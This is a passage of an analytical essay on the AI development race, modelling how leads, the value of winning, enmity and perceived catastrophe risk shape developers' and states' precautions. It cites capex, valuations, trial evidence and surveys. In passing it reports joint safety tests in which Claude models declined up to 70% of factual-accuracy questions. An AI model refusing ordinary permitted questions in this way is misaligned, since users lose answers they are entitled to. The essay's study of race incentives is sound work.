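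Lifland has modelled the effects of delays in such a period. Requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research, starting in January 2027, would delay full automation of that research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. In the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but if it is even roughly right, Anthropic gave up far less than half of a three-month lead, even though the delay lasted six weeks.

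### How much room a short lead leaves

In the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer could save two months by dropping all its precautions. On that assumption, the three-week gap between OpenAI and Anthropic would be a lead of about a third on the model's scale. The leader would choose a safety level of only a third at full enmity, but would take every precaution if enmity were a third or less. The United States, six months ahead of China, would have a lead of 3 and no reason to cut precautions at any level of enmity. If these figures are right, the pressure on an American developer to cut precautions comes from other American developers, even though executives and officials talk more about China.

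Lifland's call for many years of slowdown implies the opposite. If full precautions took five years, a six-month lead would be only 0.1 on the same scale. People who disagree about whether the United States has enough of a lead to slow down may therefore agree on how far behind China is but disagree on how long the precautions would take.

The model also assumes that the race ends when someone wins. So far, a developer that lost first place has usually been able to regain it. OpenAI has done so four times since 2023, and the last two times took about two weeks and three weeks. A company that is second for a few weeks loses sales but can recover. A small lead therefore leaves little room for safety only if rivals are hostile and winning is final. If AI research speeds up so much that nobody can catch the first company to automate it, the changes of leader since 2023 will be a poor guide to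 what happens next.

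## How much do developers and states think winning is worth?

How hard competitors race for a small lead depends on how large they think the prize is. Nobody can observe the prize directly, but economists often work out how much people value something from what they give up to get it, a method called revealed preference. If a company spends C to raise its chance of winning by p, and expects nothing else for its money, it must value winning at C/p or more. A company that spends $50 billion to gain five percentage points must therefore value winning at

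$50 billion / 0.05 = $1 trillion or more.

The calculation holds only if the company expects nothing else from the spending. Suppose the $50 billion buys a data centre that will earn $40 billion from ordinary customers, after running costs, and that the company could later sell for $5 billion. Then the company has given up only $5 billion for a better chance of winning, and the implied value of winning falls to $100 billion. If income from customers alone would cover the cost, the purchase would make sense even if winning were worth nothing.

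Outsiders also can't see p, the amount by which a company thinks its spending raises its chance of winning. The same $50 billion implies a prize of $5 trillion if the company expects a gain of one percentage point, and $250 billion if it expects a gain of twenty.

### $730 billion of capital spending

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, and more in 2027.

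Ordinary demand could explain much of this spending. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled in a year and that revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, had grown by 48%. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Cloud companies also rent computing power to competing AI developers, so they can profit whoever wins. Some of the money isn't for AI, since Amazon's cloud business accounted for only about two thirds of its capital spending that quarter.

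Google puts about 65% of its technical spending into servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest into data centres, which last between seven and 40. If the four companies split $730 billion the same way and their data centres last 20 years, a rough calculation suggests they would need about $140 billion a year from these assets, after running costs, for the first six years to earn a 10% annual return. If they expect that much, we can't infer anything about a prize from their spending. If they expect a return of only 5% while investors could get 10% elsewhere, they are giving up about $150 billion, and only that amount, a fifth of the $730 billion, could count as a bid for the prize.

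The spending is now straining even these companies. Over the past year, the cash they had left after investment fell by 70%, to $62 billion, and in the third quarter Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they took in. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, defended the spending as a "once in a lifetime opportunity", but the opportunity he described was a cloud business with a trillion dollars in revenue within five to ten years. Fitzgerald also counted mentions of superintelligence in the companies' results and found none for Amazon or Google. Executives may avoid the subject in front of investors, but they justified the spending on ordinary commercial grounds.

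### Two valuations above a trillion dollars

Anthropic sold its first public shares on 18 November at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (AP, 2026, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares closed 17% higher on their first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which implies a value of about $1.75 trillion. OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion that month at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), after first seeking $1.4 trillion (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*).

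A developer's valuation isn't enough to work out the prize for winning, because investors average over all the ways the race could end. Suppose Anthropic has a 40% chance of winning. If it would be worth $3 trillion after winning and $0.5 trillion after losing, its shares should be worth $1.5 trillion today, and the prize is the difference between the two outcomes, $2.5 trillion. If it would be worth $1.5 trillion either way, its shares should still be worth $1.5 trillion today, but there is no prize.

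Ordinary growth could justify Anthropic's price. The company lost more than $8 billion on its operations in 2025 (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). But in the first half of 2026 its revenue was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year before, and it made an operating profit of $1.62 billion, excluding share-based pay and some paper losses (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. If Anthropic eventually keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, and investors pay 25 times its annual profit, it would need annual revenue of about $320 billion in three years to be worth $1.5 trillion today and return 10% a year. That is nearly five times the present rate, which is optimistic, but it's slower growth than Anthropic has had so far and doesn't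 require rivals to lose.

### The autumn fall in AI shares

Investors became less optimistic in the autumn. On 29 October Alphabet's shares fell almost 13%, erasing about $500 billion in market value. Its search revenue had grown 12%, less than the 15% analysts had expected. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% and ended about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Chip makers' shares lost about a quarter of their value over October and November. Before the sale, Tully had reported that Anthropic might be worth $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion, so its final price may also reflect investors' reduced optimism.

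Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about how companies would finance AI, what the spending would earn, and whether the Democrats' election victory would slow the building of data centres. These worries concern profit and have little to do with who wins. Investors who expected one company to gain a decisive advantage soon would presumably worry less about one quarter of weak search advertising.

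Managers may still value winning more than their shareholders do. The four companies published their spending plans in late October, before much of the fall, so their next forecasts will be more informative. A company that keeps spending after investors lose faith either sees more demand than they do or wants something they don't value. Anthropic's spending could reflect its founders' values more than the market's because, under the terms in its filing, a company owned by its seven co-founders gets 50.1% of the vote on most matters put to shareholders.

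### Fear of spending too little, and fear of bankruptcy

Several technology executives have said that spending too little on AI is a greater danger than spending too much. In July 2024 Google's Sundar Pichai told investors that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting, partly because Google could find other uses for any spare capacity. Those other uses limit the loss from overinvesting, so his remark doesn't imply a large prize. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg came closer to the reasoning in a race model in September 2025, when he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly and missing superintelligence would be worse. The investor Gavin Baker has claimed that Google's co-founder Larry Page told colleagues he would rather go bankrupt than lose the race. This claim is second-hand, and Google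 has never spent nearly enough to bankrupt itself.

Amodei has given the risk of bankruptcy as a reason to limit spending on computing power. In a 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he guessed that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a data center" was one to three years away. Patel asked why Anthropic was not buying far more computing power if it believed this. Amodei was confident about the technology but unsure how quickly customers would pay for it, and he replied that a company has to order data centres a year or two before it knows its revenue. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and at that rate it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But if Anthropic bought $1 trillion of computing a year and took in only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy.

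A developer's refusal to buy computing power can put an upper limit on how much it values winning, just as a purchase can put a lower limit. Suppose, using invented figures, that Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion and refuses to spend an extra $50 billion that would raise its chance of winning by five percentage points but its chance of bankruptcy by ten. The added risk of bankruptcy has an expected cost of $150 billion, for a total of $200 billion. Refusing then implies that Anthropic values winning at less than $200 billion / 0.05, or $4 trillion. But a refusal may instead mean that Amodei thinks extra computing power adds little to the chance of winning. When Patel said that $1 trillion a year would surely help if a competitor was spending that much, Amodei agreed only that there would be "some gain".

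Anthropic has since become bolder. Tully found seven computing contracts in its October filing, worth $630 billion in total. Anthropic cannot cancel $441 billion of that, or about 70%, which is more than six years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. But it signed up for more as its sales grew. In the second quarter it took in $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing capacity, up from about 67 cents at the end of 2025. Sales growth like that gives a company good reason to buy more capacity, even if it doesn't care about beating OpenAI.

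### Splitting the pressure to race into three parts

Gan estimates how strong the contest for a prize would have to be to explain very fast development. In the model, three labs work through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Most of the starting values are assumptions. Gan takes four of them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, including that a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. The prize is half of the industry's final value, and the three labs split the other half equally whoever wins. If the labs were worth $4.5 trillion together, the prize would be $2.25 trillion and a losing lab would still have $750 billion.

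Each lab then decides what share of its computing power to put into making AI more capable. Gan assumes that racing labs choose 50% and calculates that, for this to be their best choice, being a year ahead must multiply a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two equally advanced rivals would then win 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were level.

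Gan expresses the pressure to race as a hurdle, meaning how much safer one more month of delay must make the world before a lab will accept it. The hurdle is

r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a head start matters and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The three parts have different causes:

- Discounting adds 0.25% a month, because money is worth less the later it comes.
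- Harm borne by others adds 0.50%. Each lab counts only a third of the danger its research creates, so it wants three times as much safety in return for waiting.
- The contest adds 7.5%, because a lab that delays is less likely to win.

The total is about 8.3%. At the 75% risk level, a lab would wait another month only if that lowered the chance of catastrophe to about 73%. If one rule bound all three labs, they would together accept the delay for a thirty-third of that improvement. Gan compares the results with and without each source of pressure:

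| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for every lab | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if done first, but only 39% if the labs already count all the danger they add. The average is 65%, though there is no single correct way to divide the gap between the contest and the labs' failure to count that danger, because each multiplies the other's effect.

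The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the prize is a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, and a head start matters as much as before, labs put only 8% of their computing power into research and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. If the prize is three quarters, they put in 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance rises to 81%. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the hurdle drops to 1.7% and the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%. If that assumed chance is below about 12%, impatience and harm to others alone would make labs race even faster than Gan assumes, so the contest isn't needed to explain the race.

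Gan's calibration can't show that developers see a large prize, because it assumes fast racing and a high risk, then calculates the contest needed to reconcile them. The calculation gives only the product of κ and π, so a large prize that depends weakly on speed would fit as well as a smaller one that depends on it strongly. A developer that thinks the risk is 5% may race at full speed for ordinary reasons. The model also leaves out revenue from customers during the takeoff period, which is a large part of what real developers compete for.

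### What interest rates imply

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, proposed a way to find out whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die. Both beliefs should raise long-term interest rates after inflation. In a simple version, the real rate is roughly

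impatience + yearly chance of catastrophe + θ × expected growth,

where θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1%, θ equal to 1, no risk of catastrophe and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If growth of 10% were coming, it would be 11%. Chow and colleagues argued that real rates were far too low for investors to be expecting either explosive growth or a catastrophe in the next few decades.

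*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, whereas the theory predicts that they would rise if each release made explosive growth or disaster seem more likely. But *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, which added models with downloadable weights, found that yields moved in opposite directions after open and closed releases. The average therefore depends on which models a researcher includes.

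Even a sharp rise in interest rates would be weak evidence of how much winning is worth, because rates depend on how much the whole economy grows, not on who collects the gains. If AI made every country rich and a dozen companies shared the profits, rates would be high even though the prize for winning was small.

### What states pay

Governments often describe the prize in larger terms than companies do. In 2017 Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, yet Russia has remained a minor player in frontier AI. American and Chinese budgets also look small for such a prize. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of American output in its most expensive year, a share equal to roughly $120 billion a year today. If the United States valued winning at one year of its output, about $30 trillion, it would be worth spending $120 billion to raise its chance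 of winning by 0.4 percentage points. The $52.7 billion in US funding for the chip industry was spread over several years and also served other purposes. China's national AI fund, about $8 billion, is a few hundredths of 1% of its annual output.

The American figure is weak evidence that the government places a low value on winning, because four American companies are already spending about six times $120 billion a year. More public money might add little to the country's chance of winning, and the government can help in cheaper ways, such as issuing building permits faster. These reasons apply less to China, whose developers have much less computing power. China can't buy chips that other countries refuse to sell, but it has also turned away chips it could have bought. Achieving the two governments' stated aims, such as setting global standards and getting most of the population to use AI,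 would be valuable but not decisive, and both countries could achieve much of what they want.

### One winner or several?

Firms have much less reason to race when several of them will share the prize. Suppose the whole market is worth $3 trillion. If the winner takes everything, raising a firm's chance of winning by five percentage points is worth $150 billion, so the firm should expect to gain by spending $50 billion to do it. If the top three firms instead get 50%, 30% and 20% of the market, moving from second place to first is worth $600 billion. Raising the chance of that move by five percentage points is then worth only $30 billion, which is less than the $50 billion it costs.

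So far the evidence favours a shared prize over a winner-take-all one. OpenAI could still raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion after Anthropic had overtaken it in revenue. Two companies can both have high valuations in a winner-take-all race while either might still win, but the second company should lose much of its value when the first pulls ahead. Companies that lost first place have also usually been able to regain it. Amodei told Patel that he expected three or four main players, as in cloud computing, because entry is so expensive and models differ in what they do well. He also thought AI lacked the network effects that made Facebook dominant, where each new user makes a service more useful to the others.

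Developers may expect the future market to differ from today's. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to build AI that improves itself and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, but this one, if real, would make the prize much closer to winner-take-all. A developer that came to believe in this risk should be willing to give up ordinary revenue, for example by turning away paying customers to free computing power for research. Doing so would be much stronger evidence than a large budget that the developer expects a decisive prize, because a company that only wanted to sell AI would have far less reason to do it.

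## How hostile are the competitors, and how much risk do they see?

A developer that expected little profit from winning might still race if it thought a rival's victory would be terrible. Armstrong and colleagues call this fear enmity, e, in their model. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e. Enmity covers only safe victories, in which the winner's AI does what its makers want.

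Enmity here means fear of what a competitor would do with an AI that worked perfectly. People often criticize competitors for other reasons, such as disliking the chief executive or doubting that the engineers can control what they build. If an executive loathes a competitor but believes the world would do equally well whichever company won, their enmity is zero. A general who admires Chinese engineers could still rate a safe Chinese victory as nearly as bad as a disaster, which would be high enmity.

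Distrust of a rival's engineers can lead to the same behaviour as enmity, though. Suppose the follower thinks the leader's AI is only m times as likely to work as the leader's safety level implies. Letting the leader win is then worth (1 − e)ms to the follower instead of (1 − e)s, and the leader's safety level falls from D/e to

D/(1 − m(1 − e)).

With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.33 if the follower fully trusts the leader's engineers. If the follower thinks those engineers are half as likely to succeed (m = 0.5), the leader chooses 0.15, the same level as with full trust and enmity of 0.65. Someone who watched only the race could not tell distrust from enmity. But the remedies differ, since good test results might remove distrust of a rival's engineers but would not reassure people who fear the rival's values.

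### The question to ask

Health economists measure how bad an illness is by asking patients what risk of death they would accept for a cure. A similar question would measure enmity directly:

*Suppose your rival is about to build superintelligence, and you know it will work as the rival intends. You can build yours first instead, but with some chance of a catastrophe that ruins everyone. What is the highest chance you would accept?*

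A competitor's enmity, e, can be measured by the highest risk of catastrophe, p, that they would accept to win rather than let a rival win safely. At that risk, they value the two outcomes equally. Winning is worth 1 − p and the rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, so p equals e. Someone who would accept at most a 30% chance of catastrophe has an enmity of 0.3.

The answer would still reflect both hostility and desire for the prize, because a person might accept the risk just to get rich. Asking the same people about a friendly competitor would help to separate the two motives. If an American official accepted a 30% risk to beat China but only a 5% risk to beat Britain, hostility would explain most of the 30%.

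No published survey seems to have asked this question, so modellers choose the number themselves. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses a single "winner's advantage", set at 1 or 0.7, to cover hostility, the benefits that spill over to the loser, and how quickly winning brings military power. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) objects to treating defeat by a rival state as equal to catastrophe, because states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. That argument implies that enmity is below 1, but not necessarily far below.

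*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. This would not require extreme hostility, because accepting a 10% risk in the question above implies an enmity of only 0.1.

### What the founders of OpenAI feared

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public some of the best evidence of what AI founders thought of their rivals. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024, accusing Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others of betraying its non-profit mission. A three-week trial began in April 2026. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

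OpenAI began partly as a reaction to Google. Musk testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI in 2015 and that there was "no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Brockman recalled a dinner at which Musk asked, "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" AI Directory, a website that summarized the court documents, also describes a 2017 message in which Brockman and Ilya Sutskever warned Musk against a structure that would let one person control OpenAI. They said it could resemble the "AGI dictatorship" they feared from competitors.

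An AI dictatorship requires an AI that obeys its owner, so this is a fear of a rival's safe victory, which is what enmity measures. The message is also more credible than testimony because its writers were trying to persuade a colleague in private, years before the lawsuit. But they also feared a dictatorship under Musk, who was on their side. Altman told the court that the founders thought no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). People who fear anyone's sole control may see little difference between a rival's victory and a badly governed victory of their own, so their enmity could be lower than their language suggests.

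OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, implied that Musk's worries about safety grew whenever someone else was in charge (Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026). Either sincere enmity or a wish for control would produce this pattern. Altman testified that Musk had sought a controlling stake and wanted control to pass to his children after his death (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). OpenAI also argued that Musk sued mainly to weaken a competitor of his own company, xAI (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

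Much of the rest was plain dislike. The Next Web reported that two days before the trial, after Brockman suggested that Musk drop his claims against individuals, Musk replied that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". Musk's lawyer asked Altman about business associates who had called him a liar. Doubts about a rival's honesty matter in a race because they make agreements harder to reach, but they don't show how bad that rival's victory would be.

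### Insults, copying and joint tests

OpenAI and Anthropic have attacked each other in public too. In February 2026 Anthropic ran ads mocking OpenAI's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT. Altman called the ads dishonest and Anthropic authoritarian. Calling Anthropic authoritarian is a criticism of how it would use its power, so it is closer to enmity than most insults, but Altman was responding to ads aimed at his main product.

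Accusations of copying are mostly about property. In the same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. A software company that wasn't thinking about superintelligence would also object to that. Anthropic did express a fear that its rivals' AI would be unsafe, warning that copied models might lack its safeguards.

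Competitors have nevertheless helped each other with safety. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results that August. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more and made more mistakes. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with harmful requests. Weeks before publication, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but said it would still allow safety tests.

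This cooperation puts a loose upper limit on enmity. A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster, so it gains nothing by making the rival's AI safer. At any lower enmity, it gains a little. Suppose the tests raise the rival's chance of success by one percentage point. If the rival wins, that help is worth a thousandth of the value of winning to a team with an enmity of 0.9. Since the tests take only some staff time and computing power, even quite hostile companies might run them, and good publicity may have been reason enough.

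The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023, is a more lasting form of cooperation. Amazon and Meta joined later, and in 2025 the members agreed to share information about threats and flaws in their models. Companies in ordinary markets also form such bodies, partly to influence regulation, so membership is weak evidence of how hostile the developers are to each other.

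On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published a joint statement on cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. Their models had found weaknesses that the companies said posed no immediate threat to the public. Both had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. A company that withholds a striking discovery gives up some publicity, so the joint statement is a little more than a friendly gesture. But both companies had already told the American government about the weaknesses, and The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked them to pause this research. Official pressure might therefore have brought the companies together even if they feared each other.

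None of these arrangements limits speed. Gan makes the same objection to the White House accord, arguing that its audits may reduce danger but that each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

Musk's conduct is the clearest example of why enmity should not be inferred from dislike. Fudenberg and Koh report that by September 2026, four months after the trial, Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all voiced support for Amodei's call to pace AI development. Personal hatred had not kept Musk and Altman from taking the same side, although speaking in favour of a slower pace required no sacrifice from them.

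### The American and Chinese publics

In the two-team formula, e is the follower's enmity towards the leader, because the follower decides whether to undercut. If the United States is ahead, its safety level therefore depends on how bad China's leaders think an American victory would be, but most surveys measure Americans' views of China.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries in which people chose between packages of AI rules. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Chinese respondents may distrust foreign governments or simply trust their own, so this result does not measure hostility.

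*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of attitudes to military AI, includes a question about trust in China on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). The average was 2.90 among 907 people who answered the American version. Converting this to an enmity of 0.68, because 2.90 lies 68% of the way from complete trust to none, would be crude. Respondents could have had in mind China's honesty, its army or its trade policy, and they weren't asked to compare a Chinese victory with a catastrophe. Their answers also varied widely, and on the same conversion one standard deviation either side of the average runs from 0.38 to 0.99.

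Other recent polls measure different things:

| Survey | People asked | Finding | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, published July 2026 | Americans | More than a third think China leads in AI | The lead |
| Public First, published June 2026 | 18,000 people in 15 countries | Most think China is ahead in capability, but it trails the US on trust | The lead, and general trust |
| Pew, February–June 2026 | More than 50,000 people in 37 countries | In many countries, people trust China more than the US or the EU to regulate AI | Trust in regulators |

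*More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* (Seth, 2026) reported the first of these polls, *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) the second, and *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026) the third. The two polls on trust covered different countries and asked about different kinds of trust, which may explain why they seem to conflict.

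Public opinion is a poor guide to the views of decision-makers. Officials can consult measurements of AI models, most of which contradict the belief that China leads. Experts and the public also differ widely about AI in general. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that 73% of experts but only 23% of the American public expect AI to have a positive effect on jobs.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that states increasingly fear uncontrolled superintelligence. Its argument relies partly on voters, who can still limit what leaders do, and it cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States could not pause because China would not. He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI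 is begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

Bessent's remark combines a forecast of what China will do with a judgement of how bad losing would be. Taken literally, the judgement implies an enmity close to 1. But Bessent was defending government policy in an interview, and within weeks the same administration agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents. A confidential survey of officials in both countries would be far more useful than such remarks, but no results from one seem to have been published.

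### How likely do researchers think a catastrophe is?

The largest survey of perceived risk dates from 2023, when Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*) questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. On one question, about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, the median answer from 1,321 respondents was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, pulled up by a minority with very high estimates. The project ran another wave in 2024 but had not published the results as of October 2025 (AI Impacts' *FAQ*).

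Answers depend heavily on who responds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question, asked of an audience at Harvard University before a discussion of the subject. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most. The organizers had also changed the wording, adding that AI development would continue unimpeded, and AI had advanced considerably since 2023.

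Anthropic has surveyed its own staff, but the main findings concern what AI will be able to do and how it will affect work, not the risk of catastrophe. The samples were 1,334 employees and 10,980 American adults (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Work*). Over half of staff, but only one in twenty American workers, thought that by 2030 AI could do at least four fifths of their current work (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026, *The AI expectations gap*). Such beliefs could make staff more worried about losing control, more eager to win, or both.

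For catastrophe itself, the best recent evidence from inside companies comes from individuals:

| Person | Date | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2023 | 10–25% | A catastrophe for civilization, including misuse by people and states |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | 2023 | 20% | AI turning out catastrophic |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 10% | AI killing everyone within ten years |
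| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | September 2026 | 70%, as reported | Human extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 2026 | About 50% | Human extinction, with no date given |

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Amodei's remark at length, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Bengio. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) gives the figures for Williams and Irving.

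These numbers are hard to compare because they cover different events and periods. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year. A 70% chance over three years is about 33% a year, but Williams's estimate is conditional. Other leaders give no number. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. His statement is more useful than a percentage for testing race models because it concerns the choice a company faces.

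### Building what you fear

When a company warns about AI but keeps building it, critics often see the warning as hypocrisy or marketing, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes. Axios adds that developers see their models weeks before the public does, so they may be warning about something real that outsiders can't yet see. The New York legislator Alex Bores, quoted by Curi and colleagues, saw a practical reason for doubt in technology companies' long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

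A company may not act on an employee's estimate of the risk, even an honest one. Hubinger was speaking for himself, and employees do not set the release schedule. A company may also care less about a catastrophe than its staff do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster matters to a firm only because it ends the firm's profits, and they note that firms would restrain themselves more readily if they counted the harm to society.

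A company can also believe the danger is high, care about it and still build, if it thinks leaving the race would make things worse. Suppose it puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% if it stays and 27% if it leaves, because a less careful developer would take its place. Staying reduces the risk by two percentage points. But if leaving would also slow the whole industry enough to lower the risk by three points, the company should leave. Its decision depends on these differences, and outsiders can learn almost nothing about them from the 25% it announces in public.

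Amodei's warning that stopping would leave AI to authoritarian powers is an argument of this kind. But if OpenAI and Anthropic each stay in the race because they think the other's AI would be more dangerous, at least one of them is wrong.

Two Anthropic researchers with similar fears drew opposite conclusions. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger and admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but stayed because he believed the company was trying its best. A survey of only their risk estimates would not have shown why they chose differently.

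### Putting enmity into the formula

The evidence supports only rough guesses. Enmity might be 0.1 to 0.6 among American AI companies, since the founders' fear of a dictatorship and the companies' exchange of safety tests suggest that it is above 0 but below 1. For the United States and China, 0.3 to 0.9 seems reasonable, given how officials talk about losing and that they would probably prefer defeat to extinction.

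The table applies the formula D/e to a three-week lead between the top two companies and a six-month lead between the two countries. It uses a short and a long figure for the time that dropping all precautions would save.

| Enmity | Companies, 2 months saved (D = 0.33) | Companies, 1 year saved (D = 0.06) | States, 2 months saved (D = 3) | States, 5 years saved (D = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
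| 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.11 |

If precautions would delay a leading company by two months, it might take all of them or accept a 44% chance of disaster, depending on where enmity falls between 0.1 and 0.6. If they would delay it by a year, the chance of disaster ranges from 40% to 90%. Almost anything a leading developer did would fit somewhere in these ranges.

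For states, D is a more important unknown than enmity, e. Doubling e has the same effect on the formula as halving D, but the range for the two countries' enmity is only threefold, while their D could be anywhere from 0.1 to 3, a thirtyfold range. A good estimate of how long full precautions would take would therefore narrow the prediction more than a perfect survey of Chinese and American leaders.

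Enmity also matters less if competitors don't know who is ahead. For teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, Armstrong and colleagues derive a safety level of

µ/(en),

where n is the number of teams and µ is how widely capabilities vary, on the same scale as D. With two teams and µ equal to 1, both take full precautions at any enmity up to 0.5, and at 0.6 the level is still 0.83. Real developers, who can test only their rivals' public models, are somewhere in between.

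Changes in enmity would be easier to test than its level. When the leader is taking less than full precautions and D stays the same, doubling the follower's enmity should halve the leader's safety level. Researchers could ask the same officials or executives the question about acceptable risk every few months, then see whether safety effort falls after they say they would accept more risk.
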